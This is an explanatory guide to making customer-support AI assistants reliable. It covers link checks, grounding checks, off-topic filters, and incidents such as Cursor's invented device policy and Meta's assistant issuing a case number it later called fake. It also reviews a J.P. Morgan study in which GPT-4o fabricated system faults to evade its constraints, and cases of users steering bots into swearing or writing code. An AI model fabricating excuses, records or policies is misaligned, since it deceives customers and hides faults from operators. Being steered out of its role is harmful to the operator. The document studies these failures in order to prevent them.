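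Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, tested an earlier, similar method. They put a tag with a random four-digit number after each sentence of the text they supplied, and asked models to include sources in their answers. Of 244 answers based on tagged text, 243 cited at least one of the supplied tags. When the same models answered without any supplied text, most of the web addresses they gave did not work. One genuine tag was enough for an answer to count as correct, even if another tag was invented. This would not matter for links, because the program looks up each label separately.

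Identifiers and exact matching both enforce the rule that only supplied links go out. With identifiers, the model doesn't have to copy a long address exactly, but operators still need a filter to remove any full address it writes instead.

With any of these checks, the operator must also decide what happens when a link fails. If the program deletes only the address, the reply may still mention a video that the customer has no way to open. The program can instead have the model rewrite the reply without the link, substitute a link to the help centre's home page, or transfer the conversation to an employee.

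### One example with four links

Consider a hypothetical broadband company that keeps its help articles on its own website and its installation videos on YouTube. Its allowlist contains both domains. Over a week, its assistant drafts replies with four bad links:

- A working YouTube video that has nothing to do with broadband, which the model remembered from its training data.
- A page on the company's own site for booking an engineer, which has never existed.
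- A help article about an old router. Staff deleted the page last month, but the retrieval index still contains its text and address.
- A login page on a domain that resembles the company's name and that nobody has registered.

| Link | Domain allowlist | Liveness test | Exact match | Exact match plus liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | Sent | Sent | Stopped | Stopped |
| Invented booking page | Sent | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
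| Deleted help article | Sent | Stopped | Sent | Stopped |
| Lookalike login page | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The allowlist stops only the login page, because the other three links are on approved domains. The liveness test misses the video, which opens normally. Exact matching misses the deleted article, because the company's index supplied the address. Exact matching and a liveness test together stop all four.

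Using both checks is also more reliable over time. If an attacker registers the lookalike domain, the login link will start to pass the liveness test, but exact matching will still block it. Whether the liveness test catches the deleted article depends on how the company removes pages. If its site redirects old addresses to the home page, the link will pass and the customer will land on the home page. To prevent this, the program can treat a redirect to a different page as a failure, and the company can delete articles from the index and the website at the same time.

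The liveness test can run outside the conversation. By default, urlhealth waits up to ten seconds for a response, which is a long time in a chat window. Since exact matching limits the assistant to a known list, the operator can test the whole list every night and remove any links that no longer open. If a page disappears in the afternoon, its link will stay on the list until the next test.

None of the checks in the table detects a link to a genuine but wrong article. If retrieval supplies five genuine articles and the model links to the wrong one, the address is still on the list and the page is live. Detecting the error requires assessing the content, much as a grounding check assesses claims.

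### Leaving the check to the model

Rao and colleagues tried a different arrangement, in which the model checks its own links. They gave three models urlhealth as a tool, along with 435 of the ExpertQA questions, and let them test and replace links over several rounds before they finished an answer. The share of dead links fell sharply:

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Links urlhealth could not classify |
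|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large for all three, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The results also list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely fabricated, which doesn't fit a total of 0.6% dead. The most likely explanation is that the 1.8% includes links the model proposed but later dropped. GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is also nearly twice the 8.5% that Rao and colleagues measured for it on the larger question set, so the size of its improvement depends partly on how they counted.

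The last column matters more for an operator. Between a tenth and a fifth of the links were marked unknown, mostly because sites blocked the automated request. The researchers opened 600 such links from the earlier ExpertQA answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links were dead but marked unknown, more than three times the 0.6% in the table.

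Self-checking also depends on the model acting on the tool's results. In a preliminary run with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 48 fabricated links remained, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction. This failure matters to operators because they often choose small models for customer service, which are cheap and fast. If a program removes every link that fails the test, the model cannot put any back.

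Open-ended research needs some form of self-checking, because nobody can list in advance every page that might be useful. A support assistant rarely needs to link so widely. The operator can exempt its link checker from any blocking on its own website, so very few links there should come back as unknown. An employee can open the few outside pages that customers need, such as a courier's tracking page, in a browser before adding them to the list of approved links.

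## Invented policies, ticket numbers and excuses

An operator can check every link against a list of approved addresses, but it can't check ordinary sentences this way because an assistant can word one fact in countless ways. Customers also get no error page when they read about a policy that doesn't exist. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 involved an invented rule, an invented record of an action, and a company's own mistake that its assistant repeated.

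### The one-device rule at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by Anysphere. In April 2025, some users found that switching to a second computer logged them out. One asked customer support why and got an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor was meant for "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Sam was an AI assistant, and Anysphere had no such rule. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News and that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Three hours had passed by the time Michael Truell, a co-founder, denied the policy on Reddit, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*.

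The logouts were a bug. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, attributes them to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The fault created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Anysphere refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began to label AI replies in its support emails. The label warns customers to be careful but doesn't make the replies more accurate.

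Anysphere has not published the trace, so outsiders can't tell what text Sam was given. The help pages are unlikely to have contained the right answer, because the company was still investigating the fault when Truell posted. Many software subscriptions limit the number of devices, so a rule of that kind was a likely way for the reply to continue. The customer had asked for a reason, much as Lindy's customer had asked for video tutorials, and the model supplied one.

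An invented policy can also hide the fault it explains. A customer who hears that the logouts are intentional has little reason to report a bug, and the support team may count the query as resolved.

### A case number for a case that may not have existed

Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos in Washington State, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name to get paid. The television station KIRO 7 reported that he spent days exchanging dozens of messages with Meta's support assistant. When he asked whether it was really passing his case on, the assistant replied that it was "actually escalating it", promised an answer from a human agent and gave him a case number.

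Fisk Bennett then asked whether the assistant had misled him by claiming to have created a ticket. It replied "Yeah, kinda" and said it had generated a fake number "to play along". This is weak evidence that the number was fake, because his question suggested the answer, as with the model that "admitted" to a Rickroll. Meta could have settled the matter from its records, but it did not answer KIRO 7's three requests for comment. The name change went through about a month after the trouble began, while KIRO 7 was interviewing Fisk Bennett.

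Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, writes that Meta's assistant could not pass a case to an employee, but he gives no source. If he is right, the assistant made a second empty promise when it offered, in the same message as its confession, to try creating a real support request.

Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that developers optimise chatbots to satisfy users, and that a fake ticket number is a valid solution by that measure if it satisfies the user. Mitchell suggests that the assistant's objective was to keep the customer away from employees, but nobody has published the instructions that could confirm this. The model may simply have imitated ordinary support messages, which often give a number after saying "I have escalated your case".

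A case number is easier to check than a policy because only the ticket system can issue a real one. As with links, the operator can let a number through only if a tool returned it during the conversation. A false "I'm escalating this" is harder to catch because it contains nothing to look up. It is more reliable to have ordinary code write the confirmation, including the case number, after the ticket system has accepted the request.

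### A typing error that the assistant confirmed

Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company, sells toilet paper by subscription. In July 2026 one of its co-founders emailed customers to say that prices would rise by "a few dollars". One customer got a different message, which said that a box of 48 rolls for $66 would become a box of 24 rolls for $69.50. That would have more than doubled the price per roll, from $1.38 to $2.90. The "24" was a typing error. The box still held 48 rolls, so the price was rising by about 5%, to $1.45 a roll.

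When the customer wrote back to question the increase, the assistant replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls and apologised for "unclear messaging", according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company shut the assistant down, sent a correction and said it had found the root cause, but did not say what it was.

CXM attributes the reply to the assistant's tendency to agree rather than admit doubt. That may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that the customer was answering the company's own email, so the conversation probably already contained the wrong figures, apparently backed by the company. A new employee might have confirmed them too. It is unclear whether the assistant could also look up the actual subscription. If it could, it either didn't or got the same wrong figures.

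### The J.P. Morgan experiment

The Meta case suggests that an assistant may invent something when it has to help but lacks the means. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) of J.P. Morgan's AI research group created that situation on purpose. They call the result constraint-evasive fabrication, in which a model invents an outside obstacle when its rules leave it no acceptable answer.

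The work began with an odd exchange during a trial of a banking agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent repeatedly refused to give billing information without a one-time password. The user then wrote that the connection to the model would die unless it complied. Three consecutive Python error messages followed. When the user offered to supply the password, the conversation continued as normal. The researchers concluded that the agent had faked a crash, because no such errors existed in the system.

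That conclusion is uncertain. The messages are formatted like errors from Tenacity, a common Python library for retrying failed calls, and the researchers mention that a Microsoft content filter blocked some of their experimental prompts as attacks. A blocked call could have caused a genuine error. But the memory addresses in the messages contain the letter w, which a genuine address can't. The crash messages did not recur in the controlled experiments.

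In those experiments, ordinary code kept track of the conversation and blocked the step that the customer wanted, such as opening a billing record. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then added instructions and restrictions level by level, most of which closed off one more way of answering honestly. The counts below are for the bank's billing agent:

| Level | What the researchers added | Way out they meant to close | Turns with an invented fault |
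|---|---|---|---|
| L0–L3 | The blocked request alone, then a warning of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints at inventing excuses | None | 0 of 360 |
| L4 | A compliance display with a countdown and alerts for violations | Revealing data | 0 of 60 |
| L5 | Removal of all billing data, and detection of breaks in character | Dropping the assigned role | 22 of 300 |
| L6 | A statement that the agent is unfamiliar with company policy | Blaming policy | 4 of 30 |
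| L7 | A ban on taking back earlier statements, and sample excuses | Retracting | 100 of 300 |
| L8 | A customer who presents evidence against the agent's story | Retreating to another story | No count given |

In the first 360 turns the agent invented no faults, but some of its honest answers were unacceptable. In 62 cases it revealed information from its prompt or the conversation, and in 26 it dropped its role, for example by saying it was only an AI. It also sent customers to other departments, the only one of these responses an operator would want.

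At L5 the agent's instructions described a single customer-record screen with a loading symbol. By turn 12 of one session it had told the customer about an "audit restriction", and by turn 19 about a delayed hand-off between the record system and a billing module, none of which its instructions mentioned. At L8, when the customer said that the bank's status page showed no problems, the agent dropped its technical claims and kept to one unfounded cover story.

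The researchers also ran eight sessions of 60 turns each, four at L5 and four at L7. Invented faults appeared in three of the four sessions at each level, in 1, 5 and 8 turns at L5 and in 18, 23 and 30 turns at L7. Rodríguez and colleagues calculate that L7 produced 3.8 times as many of these turns per session, but they average over all four sessions at L7 and only the three with invented faults at L5. Averaging over all four sessions at both levels gives a ratio of about five.

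In the other two sessions, the agent got through 60 turns without inventing a fault. It could stall instead, so the rules did not force it to fabricate, even at L7, where the researchers describe fabrication as the only reply that satisfies every constraint.

### How spontaneous the excuses were

The researchers' instructions encouraged the behaviour they call spontaneous. Each level adds to the earlier ones, so by L5 they had already allowed the agent to give plausible explanations and hinted at what kind. At L7 the agent also had sample excuses, and its simulated screen showed fragments of error messages. It completed one of these as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout". The researchers say they kept technical vocabulary out of the simulated customers' prompts, but the sample question for one customer, a software engineer, is about whether the agent is seeing a 502 error.

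The agent invented no faults at L2 or L3, so permission and hints were not enough by themselves. The count of zero at L4 is less clear, because the researchers report that the agent cited non-existent audit restrictions at that level, which they treat as a borderline case. The results fit the idea that the model made up excuses when it had both encouragement to do so and no data to give. The researchers report no test of L5 without the permission and hints, which could have separated the effect of encouragement from that of missing data.

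They also tried correcting the agent late in a conversation, by adding the customer's real balance and next payment to what it could see. The outcome depended on the timing:

- At L5, the agent gave the correct figures when they arrived at turn 5, before it had invented anything.
- When they arrived at turn 10, after one invention, it acknowledged them but went on claiming system problems.
- At turns 15 and 20, after three and six inventions, it ignored them.
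- At L7, it ignored them at both turn 10 and turn 15.

The researchers suggest a point of no return, after which a model keeps to its story. However, each result comes from a single run, and the later corrections also came in longer conversations, so length could matter as much as the earlier inventions. The agent may also have ignored the figures partly because, from L4 onwards, its rules discouraged it from revealing billing data. Operators can still take the simple precaution of having the program start a fresh model call when a system recovers during a conversation, with the correct data and without the earlier excuses.

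All the experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers accept that newer models may behave better. In the long sessions, the first invented fault came between turns 11 and 32, and many customer chats end before then. The bank has not released the code or the data. The researchers conclude that every similarly restricted assistant is "one backend failure away" from these conditions, which goes well beyond their results for one model with instructions this unusual.

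### Checking claims against the source text

A grounding check can stop many invented statements before the customer sees them. The program splits the reply into claims. A second model, or a small classifier trained for the purpose, compares each claim with the retrieved text and decides whether the text supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If a claim fails, the program can delete it, ask for a new reply or hand the conversation to an employee. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a stricter version that breaks each claim into parts and has more than one independent checker assess every part.

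Sam's explanation would split into two claims, that Cursor works with one device per subscription and that this is a security feature. If the help pages don't mention device limits, they don't contradict either claim, so the check must also fail claims that the pages don't mention. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used scoring software that checked only for contradictions. Answers written without any source text scored 0.978 out of 1, higher than the roughly 0.90 for answers based on retrieved passages, because there was no text for them to contradict.

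The same check would probably have passed the toilet-paper reply, because the company's email supported it word for word and such checks only compare a reply with the retrieved text. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), for example, measures faithfulness this way so that anyone can verify a result by reading the documents. To catch the wrong price, the program would have to accept only the subscription record as evidence for prices and ignore even the company's own emails. That would still fail if the record contained the same mistake.

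An assistant's excuse about a system fault can be checked against the program's own log, but not against help articles, which don't show whether a billing system is down at that moment. Rodríguez and colleagues propose rejecting a claimed timeout if the log records a successful call, but they have not tested this.

### How accurate grounding checks are

Even when given the source, current models add unsupported claims fairly often. *GauntletScore* cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara on which the newest models from four large developers did so at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026. A check has to catch these errors without flagging correct replies. Recall is the share of actual errors that it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

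Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, tested checks on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for consumer complaints in India. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions with reference texts, and had people label each sentence.

| Check | Tested on | Recall | Precision |
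|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | Consumer complaints | 97% | 31% |
| HHEM 2.1 | Consumer complaints | 98% | 28% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | Consumer complaints | 94% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | TRIVIA+ | 82% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | TRIVIA+ | 77% | 58% |

The first two checks are existing tools. They caught almost every error, but about seven in ten of their alarms were false, often because they flagged polite offers and questions to the customer. HalluDetect, which Anaokar and colleagues developed, raises fewer false alarms because it rates the severity of each suspected error and drops the minor ones. The comparison may favour HalluDetect, because the annotators worked from its output when they labelled the conversations. It still made mistakes. For example, it flagged an email address that the customer had supplied because the address was not in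 the legal documents. A support assistant's grounding check needs access to the conversation and the tool results as well as the help pages.

False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. In TRIVIA+, 35% of answers contained an error, and the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that it also flagged about 29% of the correct answers. Suppose an operator's assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are wrong. At the same rates, the check would catch 41 of the 50 but also flag about 279 correct replies, so only about one flagged reply in eight would actually be wrong. The real figure might be better, since Chen and colleagues chose difficult questions and the model is from 2024. An operator should still measure the false-alarm rate on its own conversations before handing every flagged reply to an employee.

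Tests with planted errors greatly overstate how well a check catches natural ones. The trained Mistral model had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1, of 0.996 on a dataset in which another model had written false answers on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that arose naturally. Claude's F1 score fell from about 0.72 to 0.62 when the reference text was longer than 5,000 characters, so an operator may get better results by giving the check only the relevant passages.

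Results also vary with the subject. LLM-AggreFact is a public collection of eleven datasets of claims and source documents. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), GPT-4o scored between 71 and 97 out of 100 across the datasets, and OpenAI's o3-mini between 77 and 94. In October 2026, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* compared the frontier model Astra with Jev, a specialised verifier that doesn't generate text, on 45 claims from each dataset. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a check accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. Astra ranged from 46% to 88% at its higher setting and Jev from 49% to 93%, and both averaged about 74%.

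The 2026 figures are lower, but the samples are too small to show that checks have got worse. In the dataset where Astra scored 46%, only eight claims were unsupported, so each one moves the result by about six percentage points. Still, there is no sign that a newer general model has solved the problem.

### Saying "I don't know" and handing over

Blocking a false claim leaves the customer without an answer, so the assistant also needs something true to say. The simplest option is a sentence such as "I don't know why this is happening, so I'm passing it to a colleague", followed by a real handoff. That would have spared the Cursor customer the false policy and given the company a bug report.

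The J.P. Morgan experiment offers some support for this remedy, since the agent invented no faults while it could still reveal data, drop its role or redirect the customer. The researchers also compare it with the bank's compliance agent, which according to their main text didn't invent faults at L5. Its formal style let it use phrases such as "I am not authorised to comment" instead. However, their appendix lists an excuse by the compliance agent at L5, about an unresponsive report service, so the comparison is weak evidence.

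Instructions alone may not prevent unsupported statements. Anaokar and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to stay within the retrieved text and avoid speculation. It made 0.77 unsupported statements per turn, against 0.82 without the instruction, and slightly more of its conversations contained at least one. A version that checked each claim and rewrote the reply made 0.59. The instruction had no clear benefit, though the comparison covers only about 30 simulated conversations per version, with HalluDetect as the judge. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies* credits its own prompt, which told the model to flag insufficient evidence, with keeping answers faithful, but does not compare them with answers written from the same passages without that prompt.

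Permission to admit ignorance can help only if the model recognises that it doesn't know. The toilet-paper assistant had a document that appeared to answer the question, so this permission would probably have changed nothing. CXM recommends a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. When a customer disputes a price or any other stated fact, the assistant should check the source system again and, if it can't, pass the conversation to a person. A failed grounding check, an empty search result or a request for a human can serve as triggers in the same way.

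Rodríguez and colleagues suggest an earlier check. Before each reply, the program would test whether the assistant's rules, data and permitted actions allow any acceptable answer. If they don't, it would hand the customer to an employee or give a safe standard reply. This too is untested, but an operator can do much of it by hand before release by listing the requests the assistant must refuse and writing a true reply for each. The researchers also warn that attackers could probe an assistant's refusals to work out its hidden rules, and a fixed reply reveals less than an improvised one.

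When the support desk is closed, nobody can receive a handoff, so the program should save the request and give the opening time rather than let the model promise a quick response. Managers may also discourage handoffs without meaning to because, according to CXM, an admission of doubt looks like a failure to anyone who measures resolution rates. An operator can reduce that pressure by counting justified handoffs separately from failed conversations and by checking a sample of conversations marked "resolved" for invented answers.

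## Assistants that leave their role or subject

Some off-script replies contain no false claims, so a grounding check would not catch them. Pepper, the ordering assistant of the US restaurant chain Chipotle, wrote computer code for people who asked for it. The code may well have been correct, but Chipotle had not set up Pepper to do this. Other assistants have sworn, insulted their own company or talked about having a mother. These failures had different causes and needed different repairs, though press reports often treat them as one kind.

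### A narrow role on a general model

An operator that wants an assistant for parcels gets a general model, trained on text about nearly everything, and describes the job in the system prompt. These instructions make replies on other subjects less likely, but they don't remove anything the model has learned.

After a Gizmodo reporter prodded it for a short while, the chatbot of Quirk Chevrolet, a car dealership in Massachusetts, discussed Harry Potter, invisibility and espionage with him until the service blocked him. The chatbots of two software companies, Glean and AutoRabit, answered off-topic questions from The Information without any prodding. Glean's recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people and answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. AutoRabit's responded to a question about psychedelic mushrooms by suggesting a smaller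 dose for first-time users.

Operators assign a role to a model that its developer has already trained to act as a helpful assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that this assistant is itself a loosely defined fictional character, which the model fills in from patterns in its training. If that is right, a model that receives a request outside the operator's instructions can fall back on this general character, which does answer questions about vodka and write code. Many off-subject replies would then be behaviour that the developer trained the model to produce but the operator does not want.

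### Olive's mother

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported odd phone conversations with its assistant, Olive. When one customer who had called to reschedule a delivery gave a date of birth at Olive's request, Olive said that its mother was born in the same year, according to CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026). eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* reports that another customer heard fake typing sounds. A third wrote that Olive had claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's angry voice.

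In a statement quoted in RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), Woolworths said that a team member had written several replies about birthdays years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that it had now removed them. The language model had seemed the obvious cause because Woolworths had announced in January that it was extending Olive with Google's Gemini. The AI Incident Database lists the case under a title that places the stories after a Gemini upgrade, but the CX Today article filed under that title says that customers would start to get the Gemini version only later in the year.

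The customers' reports partly support Woolworths' account. The remark about the mother's birth year came straight after a date of birth, which fits the mechanism Gal suggests in his University of Sydney article, where anything resembling a birthdate triggered a matching "fun fact" in an old decision tree. The Sizzle also reports that Woolworths said Olive uses pre-programmed scripts for some responses.

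The statement explains the replies about birthdays but not Olive's claim to be a real person, and The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* describes the birthday scripts as only part of the explanation. It is also unclear why customers complained in early 2026 about lines that were several years old. A change to the phone system might have led Olive to ask more callers for their date of birth, but Woolworths has not said so.

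An operator can usually quickly tell an old script from a model failure by searching its scripts for the sentence the customer heard. If the sentence is there word for word, an employee wrote it. The trace should also show whether the program called the model for that reply.

Outsiders have to experiment to tell whether a reply comes from a script or a model. They can give the same date of birth several times. A script will produce the same sentence or one of a few, while a model usually varies its wording. They can also mention a mother without giving a date, which should not trigger a script that depends on dates.

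CX Today quotes a call-centre worker who wrote on X that an AI agent, built with OpenAI, had told several customers about a promotion at work and a dead father who could not celebrate it. An employee may have written that story, or the model may have made it up after being told to sound personal. Repetition alone is weak evidence that an employee wrote it, because a model with the same prompt can tell many callers much the same story.

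The fix for Olive was to delete the scripted lines. Even a filter on replies might have missed them, because a program can send scripted text to the customer without running the checks it applies to the model's text.

### Three assistants that users steered

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the parcel firm DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel, but it could neither help nor connect him with an employee. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) recounts that he then asked it for a joke, followed by a poem about its own failings. The chatbot complied, and later, also at his request, it swore and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

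DPD told the press that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. The company said it had used AI in its chat successfully for several years. It did not say what the update had changed. A new model, a shorter system prompt or a disabled filter could have caused the error.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, before swearing, the chatbot had said it was not allowed to. A rule against swearing therefore seems to have survived the update, either in the prompt or in the model's training, and the model broke it under mild pressure. Gregory (2024) makes clear in *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* that the customer prompted the worst replies. The update may have made the chatbot easier to steer, but did not make it swear at customers unprompted. Checking each reply against a list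 of forbidden words would have stopped the swearing but not the poem, since the quoted lines contain no swear word.

Chipotle launched its chatbot Pepper in 2020 to take orders. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes it as running on Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft, rather than on ChatGPT, as many newer chatbots do. In March 2026 developers noticed that Pepper answered complex programming questions and wrote new Python code. A decision tree can't do that, so some part of the system must have used a language model by then.

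CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported on 24 March that Chipotle had stopped its assistant, Pepper, from holding irrelevant conversations. But by early June, developers had connected the service behind Pepper to a programming tool to use the model for free, and Chipotle had to change the product again. The March repair may have covered only the chat window. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had the same weakness in March, and CX Foundation found that Amazon had not yet fixed it.

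Operators usually pay the model's developer by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so strangers who use an assistant for programming can increase the operator's costs. CX Foundation warns that Chipotle risked significant costs. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor who spoke to Gizmodo, thinks the activity did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. Neither gives a figure.

The clothing retailer Gap got its assistant from Sierra, a start-up that supplies assistants to many companies. A user persuaded the assistant to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and The Information reported that Sierra apologised to Gap. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said that a "bad actor" had targeted more than a dozen of its clients, and that its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where the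 guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured".

If Sierra is right, the case comes close to a controlled comparison. One attacker tried many assistants from one supplier, and only the one whose guardrails were not working properly failed. The models behind the other assistants may have been just as easy to steer. But Sierra can count only the attempts it noticed, and blaming a wrong setting at one client is less damaging to it than admitting a weak product.

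### How well models keep to their subject

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well a system prompt alone keeps a model to its job. They wrote prompts for 21 narrow assistants, such as a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and included a standard reply for requests outside the job. In English, they asked each assistant 50 suitable questions and 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to its job. They also reworded the exam questions to look like part of the job.

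| Model | Suitable questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

The three large models did well on plain questions, but the small ones each had a serious weakness. GPT-4o mini refused most off-topic questions but also more than a third of the suitable ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every question that wasn't disguised.

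The first column matters most to an operator whose customers nearly all have real requests. GPT-5 refused 10 of 1,050 suitable questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused two, a difference of only eight. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, and the test used exam questions, which few bank customers send. An operator should therefore repeat the test with its own model and messages from its own traces.

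Lei and colleagues also added a reminder of the system prompt after each message. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but the share of suitable questions it answered fell from 97% to 57%. Lei and colleagues report an overall improvement for this model, but their own table shows its combined score falling from 79.9 to 71.4. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point on suitable questions and gained ten on disguised ones. Operators should test how such a reminder affects ordinary requests before they deploy it.

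An assistant that has answered one off-topic question is more likely to answer another, because a second off-topic answer is then a natural continuation of the conversation. In a separate test on an assistant for staff questions, the researchers let each of five models answer one disguised question and then asked more. Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral's fell from 93% to 29%, although Mistral still refused nearly all plain off-topic questions. The program could leave such exchanges out of the text it resends to the model, though Lei and colleagues did not test this.

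### Role-keeping in long conversations

An assistant may also keep to its role less well as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies that found this, one of them within eight rounds. This may happen because the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model uses to calculate its reply. The eight-round result is weak evidence about customer service because it comes from Llama 2, an old model, in conversation with itself.

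*The Assistant Axis* (2026) followed three models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each subject area, and compared the models' internal activity with the pattern typical of the general assistant character. The models stayed close to that pattern in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or the self-awareness of AI. Most support chats have a practical task, as the coding conversations did, but a chat with a distressed customer may be closer to the emotional ones.

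*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in much longer coding sessions. Some models drifted almost at once, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly drifted at all. Reminding the models of their role moved all of them back towards the expected tone. Replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary, which programs do to save space, did not reliably help.

These two studies measure whether a model keeps the developer's assistant character, but a model can do that while ignoring the operator's subject. Pepper, for example, could be polite and helpful while writing Python. Conversation length probably also explains little in the published cases, since Beauchamp said his whole conversation with DPD's chatbot took ten minutes.

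An operator can measure how conversation length affects its own assistant with fairly little effort. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reuses a shared set of dialogues instead of generating a new long one for every test question. In the same way, an operator could take stored conversations of 5, 20 and 50 turns, add the same off-topic question to the end of each and count the refusals.

### Filters on requests and replies

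A scope filter does not depend on the main model remembering its job. It can check the customer's request, the assistant's reply or both.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a request filter in an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Before the program searches its documents, it makes a short call to a language model to label the message as on-topic or off-topic. Greetings and questions about methods in structural biology count as on-topic, while sales pitches, job applications and spam count as off-topic. This broad definition of on-topic is sensible, because a filter that accepted only questions covered by the help pages would reject users who opened with a greeting. Stopping an off-topic message at this point also avoids an unnecessary search and reply.

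A request filter has trouble with short messages such as "what about the other one?", which make sense only with the earlier conversation. A user can also change the subject gradually, through messages that look harmless one at a time. A reply filter checks the assistant's answer before the customer sees it, regardless of how the conversation got there. Swearing from a parcel firm's assistant or Python code from a restaurant's would be easy to detect. But the operator has already paid for the reply by then, and every customer waits a little longer because the program has to hold the text back until the check is complete.

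The system in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) uses both kinds. Its request filters block attempts at manipulation, questions about internal processes, requests for products outside its remit and any message not in English. The language rule can exclude people with a relevant problem, who then need another way to get help. The engineers tested the request filters on harmless messages as well as thousands of attacks; on attacks alone, a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

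### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose customers send 100,000 messages, of which 100 are off-topic. A filter catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

correct flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95

wrong flags = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

More than nine in ten flagged customers had a proper request, even though the filter is right about 99% of all messages. The result depends heavily on how common off-topic messages are and on the rate of wrong flags:

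| Off-topic messages per 100,000 | Proper messages wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |

The last row could describe a week in which an assistant goes viral, as Pepper did, and thousands of people come to play with it. The same filter is right most of the time in such a week, so an operator might reasonably respond more strictly than usual.

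Running separate filters on requests and replies catches more improper messages but also wrongly flags more proper ones. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 proper messages and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will wrongly flag nearly 2,000.

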